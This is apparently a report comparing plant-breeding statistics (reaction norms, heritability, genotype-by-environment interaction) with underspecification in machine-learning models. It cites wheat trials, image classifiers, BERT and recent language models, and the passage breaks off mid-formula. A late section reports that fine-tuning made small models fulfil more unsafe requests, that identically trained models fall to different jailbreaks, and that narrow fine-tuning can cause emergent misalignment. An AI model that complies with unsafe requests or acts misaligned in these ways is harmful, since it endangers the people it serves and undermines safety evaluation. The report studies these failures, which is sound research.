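# Crossing reaction norms and underspecified machine-learning models: can quantitative genetics measure AI robustness?

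## Genotypes, trained models and changes of environment

Quantitative genetics is the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, such as height, growth rate or crop yield. Breeders use it to decide which plants or animals to breed from, but the better of two varieties in one environment may be the worse in another. People who train machine-learning models face a problem that looks very similar. Two models can score the same on ordinary test data, and then one does much worse than the other when the data change. Breeders have well-developed statistical measures for their problem, but it is less clear that these measures work for models.

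### Wheat at two levels of nitrogen

A field trial in Indiana supplies an example with numbers. Russell, Guzman and Mohammadi (2020), in *Cultivar, Trait and Management System Selection to Improve Soft-Red Winter Wheat Productivity*, report on 30 experimental lines of wheat that they grew for two seasons, with and without a spring dose of nitrogen fertilizer. Three of the lines yielded as follows, in kilograms of grain per hectare:

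| Line | No spring nitrogen | Spring nitrogen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PU15 | 5,874 | 7,098 | 1,224 |
| PU08 | 5,698 | 7,391 | 1,693 |
| PU17 | 4,696 | 5,483 | 787 |

Without the spring nitrogen, PU15 beat PU08 by 176 kilograms. With it, PU08 beat PU15 by 293.

A reaction norm is the curve that shows how one genotype's trait changes across environments. (A genotype is an organism's genetic makeup, which the plants of one inbred line very nearly share.) Here, each line's reaction norm is its yield plotted against nitrogen, with the points joined. When the differences between genotypes depend on the environment, their reaction norms are not parallel, and geneticists call this genotype-by-environment interaction. PU15 and PU08 show a rank reversal, since each yields more than the other in one environment and their reaction norms cross. PU15 and PU17 show only a change in spread, since PU15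 leads in both environments but its lead grows from 1,178 kilograms to 1,615. Breeders call these two cases "crossover" and "non-crossover" interaction, the terms used in *Analysis of Genotype x Environment Interaction by Graphical Techniques* (Fernandez, 1991).

Researchers usually measure the interaction between two lines by subtracting one line's gain from the other's. The difference is 469 kilograms for PU15 and PU08, and 437 kilograms for PU15 and PU17. The two interactions are almost the same size, but of the two choices a farmer might face, only the one between PU15 and PU08 depends on how much fertilizer the field will get.

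The comparison between PU15 and PU08 is weak evidence on its own. If each yield in the table averages eight plots (four in each season), the trial's residual variance implies a standard error of about 290 kilograms for the difference between two lines. Each line's lead over the other is about that size or smaller, so the crossing may be due to chance variation in soil and weather. The better evidence is the statistically significant interaction between nitrogen and genotype that Russell and colleagues found across all 30 lines.

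Measurements in two environments give only the ends of a reaction norm. A textbook passage, *Genetic and environmental effects can interact in unpredictable ways*, describes two strains of corn grown in soils with increasing amounts of nitrogen. One strain yields about the same in every soil, so its reaction norm is nearly flat, while the other's yield climbs steeply. The flat strain yields more in poor soil and the steep one yields more in rich soil. At intermediate nitrogen levels they yield about the same, so a breeder who tested them only there would conclude that it doesn't matter which one to plant.

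The Leipzig zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the term *Reaktionsnorm* (reaction norm) in 1909, after raising pure lines of the water flea *Daphnia* at different nutrient levels and plotting their head height against food supply, as Peirson recounts in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*. Woltereck used the term for the whole set of curves. Biologists began using it for each single curve in the 1920s, according to Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar (2015) in *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research*.

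### Variance, heritability and Falconer's two traits

Measured yields differ from line to line because the lines differ genetically, some patches of soil are better than others, and some lines happen to suit a particular season. Geneticists measure each of these contributions as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variances from independent causes add up. Genetic variance is the part that comes from genetic differences between the lines, and broad-sense heritability is its share of the total variance. Crews and colleagues distinguish this from narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the additive part of the genetic variance, where the effects of separate genes sum.

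For trials like the one in Indiana, with two seasons and four plots per season, Russell and colleagues compute broad heritability within each nitrogen treatment as

H² = G / (G + L/2 + E/8)

where G is the genetic variance, L is the variance from lines doing unusually well or badly in a particular year, and E is whatever variation remains. Suppose G is 30, L is 20 and E is 40, in any units. Heritability is then 30 / (30 + 10 + 5), or 0.67. With a single plot in a single year it would be 30 / (30 + 20 + 40), or 0.33, for the very same wheat. So the figure describes a set of lines together with a way of measuring them, and more plots will raise it.

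Heritability also changes with the environment. Bänziger, Betran and Lafitte (1997), in *Efficiency of high-nitrogen selection environments for improving maize for low-nitrogen target environments*, analyzed 14 trials of tropical maize in Mexico and found that heritability of yield averaged 29% lower in nitrogen-poor soil. The error variance was about the same in both soils, but the genetic variance was smaller in the nitrogen-poor soil. The maize lines differed less from one another there, which made the good ones harder to pick out.

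Heritability concerns one environment at a time. To connect two environments, the Edinburgh geneticist Douglas Falconer adapted a method that breeders already used for two different traits affected by some of the same genes, such as body weight and litter size. Falconer (1952), *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, proposed treating one trait in two environments as two traits. In Falconer (1960), *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, growth on a rich diet is one trait, growth on a poor diet is another, and the genetic correlation between them measures how similar they are genetically. A value near +1 means that the genotypes that grow best on the rich diet also grow best on the poor diet. A value near zero means that a genotype's merit on one diet does not help predict its merit on the other. With the correlation and the two heritabilities, a breeder can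 also predict how much of the improvement from selecting in one environment will carry over to the other.

Falconer (1990), in *Selection in different environments*, works out how the genetic correlation relates to reaction norms drawn as lines on a graph. Parallel reaction norms give a correlation of +1. So do reaction norms that fan out from a single point outside the range of the two environments, even though the gaps between genotypes widen. If all the lines cross at one point between the two environments, the correlation is −1. The genetic correlation therefore reflects changes in the order of genotypes but not a pure change in their spread, which has to be measured from the variances.

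Genotypes can change rank between environments even when the correlation is high. Falconer compared the heights of ten inbred lines of a tobacco species, *Nicotiana rustica*, in the two most extreme of eight growing environments. The genetic correlation was 0.93, yet seven of the 45 pairs of lines changed order. For the five wheat lines whose yields Russell and colleagues tabulate, the correlation between low-nitrogen and high-nitrogen yields works out at 0.94, but PU15 ranks first without spring nitrogen and third with it. (This is a correlation between measured yields, and the wide range of yields among the five lines raises it.) A correlation summarizes the whole set of genotypes, while most people who run a trial want to know which ones rank highest.

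The correlation also depends on which two environments are compared. In the Mexican maize trials, Bänziger and colleagues found that it was generally positive but fell as nitrogen shortage cut yields more severely. A classroom exercise, *Practical Basic concepts of GxE*, gives a more extreme example, with environments numbered from −2 to 2. Performance in environment −2 correlates at 0.93 with performance in environment −1, but at −0.50 with performance in environment 2.

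### Models that tie on the ordinary test

A machine-learning model of the kind discussed here is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and returns a prediction, such as a label. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a collection of examples with known answers. The training distribution is the population those examples come from. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same population, usually ones that the engineers set aside at random before training. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different population, such as scans from another hospital or photographs from another make of camera.

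A pipeline is the whole procedure that trains and validates a model. Most pipelines choose the starting weights and the order of the training examples at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Running the same pipeline on the same data with two different seeds produces two different models. Engineers have usually treated such models as interchangeable if they score equally well on the in-distribution test.

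D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is a mistake. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good in-distribution scores, and they show that such models can behave very differently elsewhere. The formal version starts from the set F of all models the pipeline could in principle choose. Write P for the training distribution and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on examples from P:

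R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

The pipeline searches for a model with low risk and checks the result on in-distribution data. F contains a subset, F∗, of models whose risk is minimal or negligibly higher. Because the pipeline evaluates models only by their performance on P, it has no basis for choosing among those in F∗. Some of them may rely on features that work in every environment, and others on features that happen to work in the training data. Which kind the pipeline produces can depend on the seed.

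A toy case shows how little it takes. Suppose that in the training data two features, x₁ and x₂, both always equal the number y that the model has to predict. Any model of the form

f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

then predicts y perfectly, whatever the value of a, and no in-distribution test can separate a model with a = 0.9 from one with a = 0.2. Now let x₂ drift by 2 units while x₁ stays correct. The squared error is 0.04 for the first model and 2.56 for its rival. If x₁ drifts by 2 units and x₂ stays correct, the errors are 3.24 and 0.16. The models tie in-distribution and reverse rank between the two kinds of drift, much like the corn strains for a breeder who has only seen them in middling soil. The toy also exposes an awkward point for the genetic measures. If every model has the same true in-distribution score, there is no variance there, and without variance in both environments a correlation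 is undefined.

Stress tests expose such differences by evaluating a model on data deliberately changed or selected to probe what it relies on. D'Amour and colleagues use three types. A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the scores. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data from a new distribution, such as the same photographs with noise added. A contrastive evaluation changes one input at a time and checks whether the model's output changes when it should not. Shifted evaluations most closely match a field trial because they give each model one average score per environment. The groups in a stratified evaluation can also serve as environments.

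Besides underspecification, models can fail on new data because the best in-distribution score requires relying on a feature that misleads elsewhere, which this report calls structural conflict. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried real information about the doctors' judgment, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the ordinary test. Under structural conflict, two identically trained models should fail in the same way and their reaction norms should drop together, whereas under underspecification the norms should start together and then separate. D'Amour and colleagues therefore examine both how much models differ on a stress test and how far their average falls.

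### Matching the two vocabularies

The parallel with the wheat trial is close enough to write down term by term.

| Quantitative genetics | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Genotype, such as one wheat line | Trained model, with its final weights |
| Growing environment | Test distribution |
| Trait, such as yield | Performance, such as accuracy |
| Replicate plants or plots | Test examples |
| Reaction norm of a genotype | Curve of one model's performance across test distributions |
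| Genetic variance | Variance in true performance between models |
| Broad heritability | Reliability: the share of variance in measured scores that reflects true differences between models |
| Genetic correlation between environments | Correlation between true performance on two test distributions, over a stated set of models |

The unit in the table's right column is the individual trained model. A pipeline is more like a breeding population, since it can produce many different individuals. Some of the matches are looser than they appear in the table. The clearest example is that models that differ only in their seed have no parents and inherit nothing from one another.

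Even if every match were perfect, the comparison might be of little use. Engineers already publish tables of each model's score on each test, which show which model came first on which test. The genetic measures are calculated from the same scores, so it remains to be settled whether engineers can learn more from them than from the table about robustness, a model's capacity to keep performing well when the data change.

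## Testing whether models with equal scores differ under new conditions

The genetic measures are worth applying to a pipeline only if its models differ in ways that the ordinary test misses. D'Amour and colleagues check this with a procedure that resembles a variety trial, except that the engineers make the varieties themselves by running one pipeline many times.

### The protocol

1. Train the same pipeline repeatedly on the same data, changing only the seed or some other detail that should not matter.
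2. Score every model on in-distribution test data and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
3. Score every model on stress tests that suit the intended use, such as images from a new camera for a medical model.
4. Examine how the stress-test scores vary from model to model.

In the last step, D'Amour and colleagues first look at how much the models' scores vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across seeds on the ordinary test and 2 points on the stress test, most of the difference between the models doesn't show up on the ordinary test. When the two tests use different scales, the researchers compare the spread with an outside reference, such as the gap between models of different designs.

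They also check whether the ordinary scores predict the stress-test scores. If models that did slightly better on the ordinary test also did much better on the stress test, an engineer could just pick the top scorer, and the models would not really have been equal to begin with. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two tests rank the models. This is a rough version of the cross-environment correlation. It uses measured scores instead of true performance, so test noise pulls it toward zero.

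The variation also has to be systematic. A small stress test will produce a wide spread of scores even among equally good models, because a few lucky or unlucky examples can change a score a lot. When chance might explain the spread, D'Amour and colleagues sometimes use a permutation test. They shuffle the data many times, recompute the spread each time, and count how often the shuffled data produce a spread at least as wide as the real one.

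Changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models a pipeline could produce. Engineers also make fairly arbitrary choices about batch size, learning rate and optimization method, and other choices might have led to quite different models with equally good scores. Clear differences between models trained with different seeds are therefore good evidence of underspecification, but a pipeline may still be underspecified if no such differences appear.

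### Failing differently and failing alike

A fall in the average score is not enough to show underspecification, because structural conflict also lowers the average. For example, two pipelines, A and B, could each produce five models that all score 90% on the ordinary test and average 70% at a new hospital. The models from A might score 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71 there, while those from B score 55, 62, 71, 78 and 84.

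Pipeline A looks like a case of structural conflict, since its models all fail together. Training more models wouldn't help, so the engineers need different data or a different training objective. Pipeline B is underspecified. It already produces a model that scores 84%, but the engineers can't identify that model from the ordinary test.

Underspecification can cause serious problems even without a structural conflict, as D'Amour and colleagues show with a simulated epidemic. They generated case numbers from a standard set of equations, then fitted the same equations to the early part of the outbreak. The two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference.

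Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a ten-day illness fits the data, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, but a transmission rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness also fits, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The standard formula for the peak of such an epidemic predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once with the ten-day illness, and less than 5% with the two-day illness. The forecast depends on the value of D, the length of the illness, from which the fitting procedure happens to start.

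In real data, the two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that rewards catching true cases without false alarms. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell on average and spread out.

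In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so the pipeline could get its best score without the time of day. This is evidence against structural conflict as the cause of the lower average, even though the hour at which doctors order a test partly reflects how worried they are. Removing a suspect feature and retraining tests for structural conflict more directly than comparing seeds does, because models can also fail in the same way for other reasons, such as a shared network design or shared starting weights.

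### Images, eye scans and polygenic scores

The main case studies date from 2020, and their models are small and old by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, each with a different seed. They also fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

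| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the standard deviation of their accuracy is more than 20 times as large, and most of them score between 15% and 25%. The standard deviation does not show how much the models' ranking also changes. The extra spread depends heavily on the type of damage, and changing the brightness adds very little. A bigger and better network, BiT, does not eliminate the spread, as its models vary less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more than twice as much on images with changed contrast.

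Accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor guide to accuracy on the damaged images. For both networks, the confidence intervals for all correlations between the two included zero. With 50 models, though, a true correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily go undetected, and with 30 models an even larger one could. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that just includes zero, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. Choosing the BiT model with the highest ordinary accuracy would therefore have helped somewhat on ObjectNet.

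The models' scores on ObjectNet differ only slightly, but a permutation test showed that a spread this wide would be very unlikely if errors fell at random among the models (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT). On the ordinary photographs, the models varied about as much as chance would predict. Models with similar average scores can also disagree on many individual photographs. Two ResNet-50 models give different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

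In the medical example, ten models diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and differ only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen diseased eye as more suspicious than a healthy one. The scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Some extra variation would be expected from the smaller sample, which had 287 photographs against 3,712 in the ordinary test. But a statistical test that allowed for this difference still gave p = 0.007. Two of the models also gave similar probability estimates on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the new type.

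A polygenic score is a simple linear model that predicts a person's trait from many genetic variants. Here the score is the counterpart of a wheat line, and people's genotypes are the input. People usually inherit clusters of nearby variants together, so the training data can't show which variant in a cluster matters. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the same clusters. They trained the scores on data from mostly British people, then tested them on other British people and on people the study classed as non-British.

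The 1,000 scores were about equally accurate for the British test group, but their accuracy varied far more for the non-British group. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.20. If the results follow a roughly normal distribution, then for two scores picked at random, the one that is more accurate for British people is also more accurate for non-British people about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The standard method of choosing variants had a slight advantage in the British group and none in the non-British group.

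### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest differences between seeds appear in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, then one of the best language models available, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

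On the ordinary test, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a stress test called HANS, which detects reliance on crude shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made out of its words. That assumption is right quite often in the training data, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Test noise can't explain this range, because even if the test had only 100 pairs, the standard error of a model's score would be at most 5 points.

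Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs, so most of the models did much worse than guessing and the best did only modestly better. The seed determined how strongly a model relied on the shortcut, but no seed produced a model that had mastered the grammar.

The variation was also confined to certain kinds of sentence. The models were reasonably consistent on five of HANS's six main categories, and even within the sixth, they all did badly on one type of sentence. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor," they nearly always inferred that the student had stopped the doctor, and none of the 100 got more than 4% of such pairs right. An engineer who used only these sentences as a stress test would conclude that identically trained models fail alike, while one who used only the swapped pairs would conclude that the pipeline is badly underspecified. The result depends on the stress test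 as well as the pipeline, just as we can learn little from an interaction between genotypes and nitrogen about how the same genotypes respond to drought.

D'Amour and colleagues later found the same kind of instability in a larger version of BERT, for which they varied the seed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. On a task that required working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed a lot in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Stereotyping had almost no relation to accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.08), so a model did not need the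 stereotypes to score well, which counts against structural conflict.

Some of these differences may be detectable without a stress test. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of McCoy and colleagues' models on the word-overlap sentences and joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy on the ordinary test. Joining a good model to a bad one reduced it significantly when the join came more than about three-quarters of the way through the network. So ordinary data can reveal a difference that ordinary scores do not. But Brown and colleagues already knew from the stress test which models belonged in which group, and did not try to sort the models without that knowledge.

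### Cases with little extra spread

Some of the differences in these studies are no larger than chance would produce. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to classify skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, especially types II and IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much accuracy would vary in random groups of the same sizes. The variation for types II, III and V was similar to that in the random groups (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42), and only type IV varied unusually widely (p = 0.03). When researchers test four groups, at least one p-value that low will occur by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

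A broader challenge comes from WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes of environment, such as new hospitals, new countries and wildlife cameras in new places. Standard models, trained at least three times on each dataset, performed substantially worse in the new environments on every dataset, but their scores did not vary much between runs. Excluding two datasets where the out-of-distribution score comes from a small subgroup, WILDS reports an average standard deviation across runs of 2.0% in-distribution and 2.6% out-of-distribution.

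This comparison is less direct than it looks. For five of the eight remaining datasets, the in-distribution figure comes from separate models, which the builders trained on data that included some of the shifted environment. In the other three, the same models took both tests:

| Dataset | In-distribution spread | Out-of-distribution spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Tumor detection | 5.2 | 6.4 |
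| Code completion | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The tumor models would not pass the second step of D'Amour and colleagues' protocol because they already differ by several points on the ordinary test. The wildlife and code models give better evidence, and their spread did not grow when the environment changed. Most datasets have so few runs that the individual figures are imprecise, but none is close to the 20-fold increase for pixelated photographs.

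WILDS suggests a reason. Most of its training sets cover several environments, and it uses a validation set from yet another environment to choose between models. Both steps give the pipeline some basis for preferring models that cope with change, which an underspecified pipeline lacks. If this explanation is right, large differences between seeds are mainly a problem for pipelines that train and choose models in a single environment. The type of stress test probably matters too. Each category of sentence in HANS targets a single known shortcut, whereas a new hospital changes many things at once, and the effects on different models may partly cancel out.

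### Large language models since 2025

BERT has a few hundred million parameters (adjustable weights), and most language models in use today are far larger. Training such a model many times is expensive, so recent studies tend to use few seeds or small models. They also tend to skip part of the protocol.

Some studies don't include a stress test. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, with five random seeds on each of 13 standard language tasks. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.07 points on a large dataset of paired questions, but 18 points on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, so those models were not equal even on the ordinary test. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but a typical pair of models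 still disagreed on about 5% of the questions, so the seed changed which questions each model got wrong while hardly changing how many.

The evidence on pretraining is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, all on the same data. The runs were largely stable, with some exceptions, in their performance on downstream tasks, their internal representations and the course of their training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows the scores of ten of these models on bias benchmarks at 40 points during training. Pretraining runs need to be compared because varying only the fine-tuning seed cannot reveal differences that arose during pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three fine-tuning seeds to measure the contribution of chance, traces the cognitive biases of language models mainly to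 pretraining.

Differences between seeds might matter most for safety. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can make them less likely to refuse, even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave every fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

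Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this variation arises because a language model picks its words partly at random unless its temperature setting is zero, so the same model can refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. To account for this, Fraser and colleagues tested at zero temperature, where only the seed can cause differences, and also tested single models five times. At the higher temperature, the variation from the seed and the variation from random word choice added up.

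Their study shows that one fine-tuned model is weak evidence for a claim about safety. It is less conclusive about underspecification because they did not check whether the five models performed equally well on their fine-tuning task. The results also may not apply to commercial systems. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service, the model became less harmful, and they suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards that outsiders cannot see.

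Total harmfulness can also hide differences in how models fail. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), models from the same training procedure can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Two such models could have the same overall failure rate and still need different protection.

Some evidence suggests that models with equal scores may also fail in similar ways under new conditions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied cases in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. If the narrow task did not determine the broader behavior, some training runs should learn the task equally well and behave better on those questions. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce such runs by varying the learning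 schedule, but found no strong examples among runs with similar or lower training loss. They may not have searched widely enough, but their result is a reason not to assume that a better model with the same score always exists.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek. They compared several training recipes before rerunning one with different seeds. Three seeds gave average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured until then, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

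The same three models barely differed in other traits. All of them reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its poor score may reflect formatting rather than reasoning. Breeders know that two traits of the same plants can also vary by very different amounts. Engineers have to measure each trait of their models, because a pipeline can be stable in one and unstable in another.

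Three runs are enough to show that a problem exists but not to measure its size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the standard deviation between seeds at 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The same formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives an interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate for ten models, and about 0.8 to 1.25 times for 50. They also calculate that, if the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

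## Telling a true reversal of rank from a change in spread

When models score about the same on the ordinary test but differ on a stress test, their reaction norms fan out from nearly a single point. An engineer can then choose whichever model does best on the stress test, since it will do almost as well as the others on ordinary data. If the reaction norms cross, the better model depends on which kind of data will arrive.

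Iowa State University's *G x E* (2021) lists Allard and Bradshaw's four types of interaction for two genotypes. In three of them, the same genotype is ahead in both environments. The fourth combines unequal variability with uncorrelated responses from the two genotypes.

### What counts as a crossing

The reaction norms of two models, A and B, cross only if A is truly better in one environment and B in the other. Chance differences in measured scores can easily produce a false crossing. Suppose the models are exactly equal on ordinary data and B is much better on a stress test. Half the time, chance will put A slightly ahead on the ordinary test, and the measured reaction norms will then cross.

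A simple safeguard is to test the two leads separately and accept a crossing only if both are statistically significant. To keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, each lead has to exceed about 1.65 times its standard error. The risk is highest when a pair truly ties in one environment and differs hugely in the other, because then only one of the two tests can go wrong. For the wheat lines PU15 and PU08, neither lead reaches this threshold.

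The 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, which differ only in their seeds, do no better when the two environments are ordinary and pixelated photographs. Two of these models typically disagree on 16% of the 50,000 ordinary test photographs, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most 0.18 points. If it is that large, a lead would have to reach about 0.3 points to count. But the models' scores on ordinary photographs have a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, so the average gap between two models is about 0.12 points. Some of the 1,225 possible pairs will still differ by more than 0.3 points. Luck could explain those pairs, since D'Amour and colleagues found nothing unusual about the spread of ordinary scores in a permutation test (p = 0.203).

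### Splitting the interaction into two parts

Geneticists can divide the interaction in a set of genotypes into two parts, one from unequal spread and one from imperfect correlation. Robertson first showed how to do this in 1959, and Muir and colleagues published methods for it in 1992, according to Ding, Tier and colleagues (2008) in *Multi-environment trial analysis for Pinus radiata*.

With two environments the derivation is short. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of true performance in the two environments, and r the correlation between them. Take one model and subtract the average of all models from its score in each environment, which leaves u₁ and u₂. Without interaction these two numbers would be equal, because the model would be equally far above or below average in both places. With interaction, each number lies (u₁ − u₂)/2 from their midpoint, one above it and one below.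 The two squared distances add up to half of (u₁ − u₂)², and averaging over all models gives the interaction variance:

V = ½(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

Since s₁² + s₂² equals (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂, this is the same as

V = ½(s₁ − s₂)² + s₁s₂(1 − r)

The unequal-spread part, ½(s₁ − s₂)², is zero if the models are equally spread out in both environments. The imperfect-correlation part, s₁s₂(1 − r), is zero if the correlation is 1. *Gene-by-Temperature Interactions and Candidate Plasticity Genes for Morphological Traits in Drosophila melanogaster* applies this formula to traits such as wing size and shape in lines of fruit flies at 17°C and 25°C.

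For the ResNet-50 models, s₁ is 0.11 points on ordinary photographs and s₂ is 2.4 points on pixelated ones. The confidence interval for the correlation between the two conditions includes zero, so r = 0 is a reasonable working value. The unequal-spread part is ½ × 2.29² = 2.62, and the imperfect-correlation part is 0.11 × 2.4 = 0.26. Unequal spread therefore accounts for about 91% of the interaction. The true share is higher if test noise accounts for most of the 0.11 points.

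This percentage is only weak evidence about the ranking, though. Even if the ranking on the pixelated photographs were the exact reverse of the ordinary one (r = −1), unequal spread would still make up 83% of the interaction, because one standard deviation is more than twenty times the other.

The split is more informative when the models clearly differ in both environments, as they do on two kinds of damaged photographs. Here too, D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between the models' performance on one kind of damage and on another, so the table again uses r = 0.

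| Models | Tests compared | Standard deviations (points) | Unequal spread | Imperfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Undamaged, pixelated | 0.11, 2.4 | 91% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | Pixelated, changed contrast | 2.4, 0.8 | 40% | 60% |
| BiT | Pixelated, changed contrast | 0.8, 1.9 | 28% | 72% |

The damaged test sets are as large as the ordinary one, and test noise explains little of a 0.8-point standard deviation. Many of the crossings between pixelation and changed contrast should therefore be real. An engineer who picks the best ResNet-50 model for pixelated images has no reason to expect it to be a good one for images with changed contrast.

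D'Amour and colleagues' theoretical example has the same structure. They analyze a simple network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that only the last layer learns. Two such networks with different random weights have the same expected loss on ordinary data. Shifting the inputs in a direction chosen to hurt one network raises its loss more than the other's. By symmetry, a shift aimed at the other network would reverse that ranking.

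With enough genotypes, breeders can test whether the change in rank and the change in spread are each larger than chance would produce. Ding and colleagues analyzed the trunk diameters of radiata pines at five Australian sites. Their full model gave each site its own genetic variance and each pair of sites its own correlation. They refitted it with every correlation set to 1, and again with the genetic variances set equal. Both restrictions made the fit significantly worse, so the pines changed rank between sites and also differed more at some sites than at others.

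Confusing changes of rank with changes in spread can mislead a breeder about which genotypes are stable. Waters, van der Werf and colleagues (2023), in *Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis*, studied 652 barley genotypes in 15 environments. The slope of a genotype's reaction norm, a common measure of stability, correlated at only about 0.25 with a measure based on changes of rank alone. When the researchers removed the effect of unequal spread from the slopes, the correlation rose to between 0.80 and 0.85.

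### How many pairs change places

The split measures interaction in squared points, which are hard to interpret. An engineer may prefer to know how often two models change order. If true performance in the two environments follows a bivariate normal distribution, in which both sets of scores are bell-shaped and any relation between them is a straight line, the share of pairs that change order is

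arccos(r)/π

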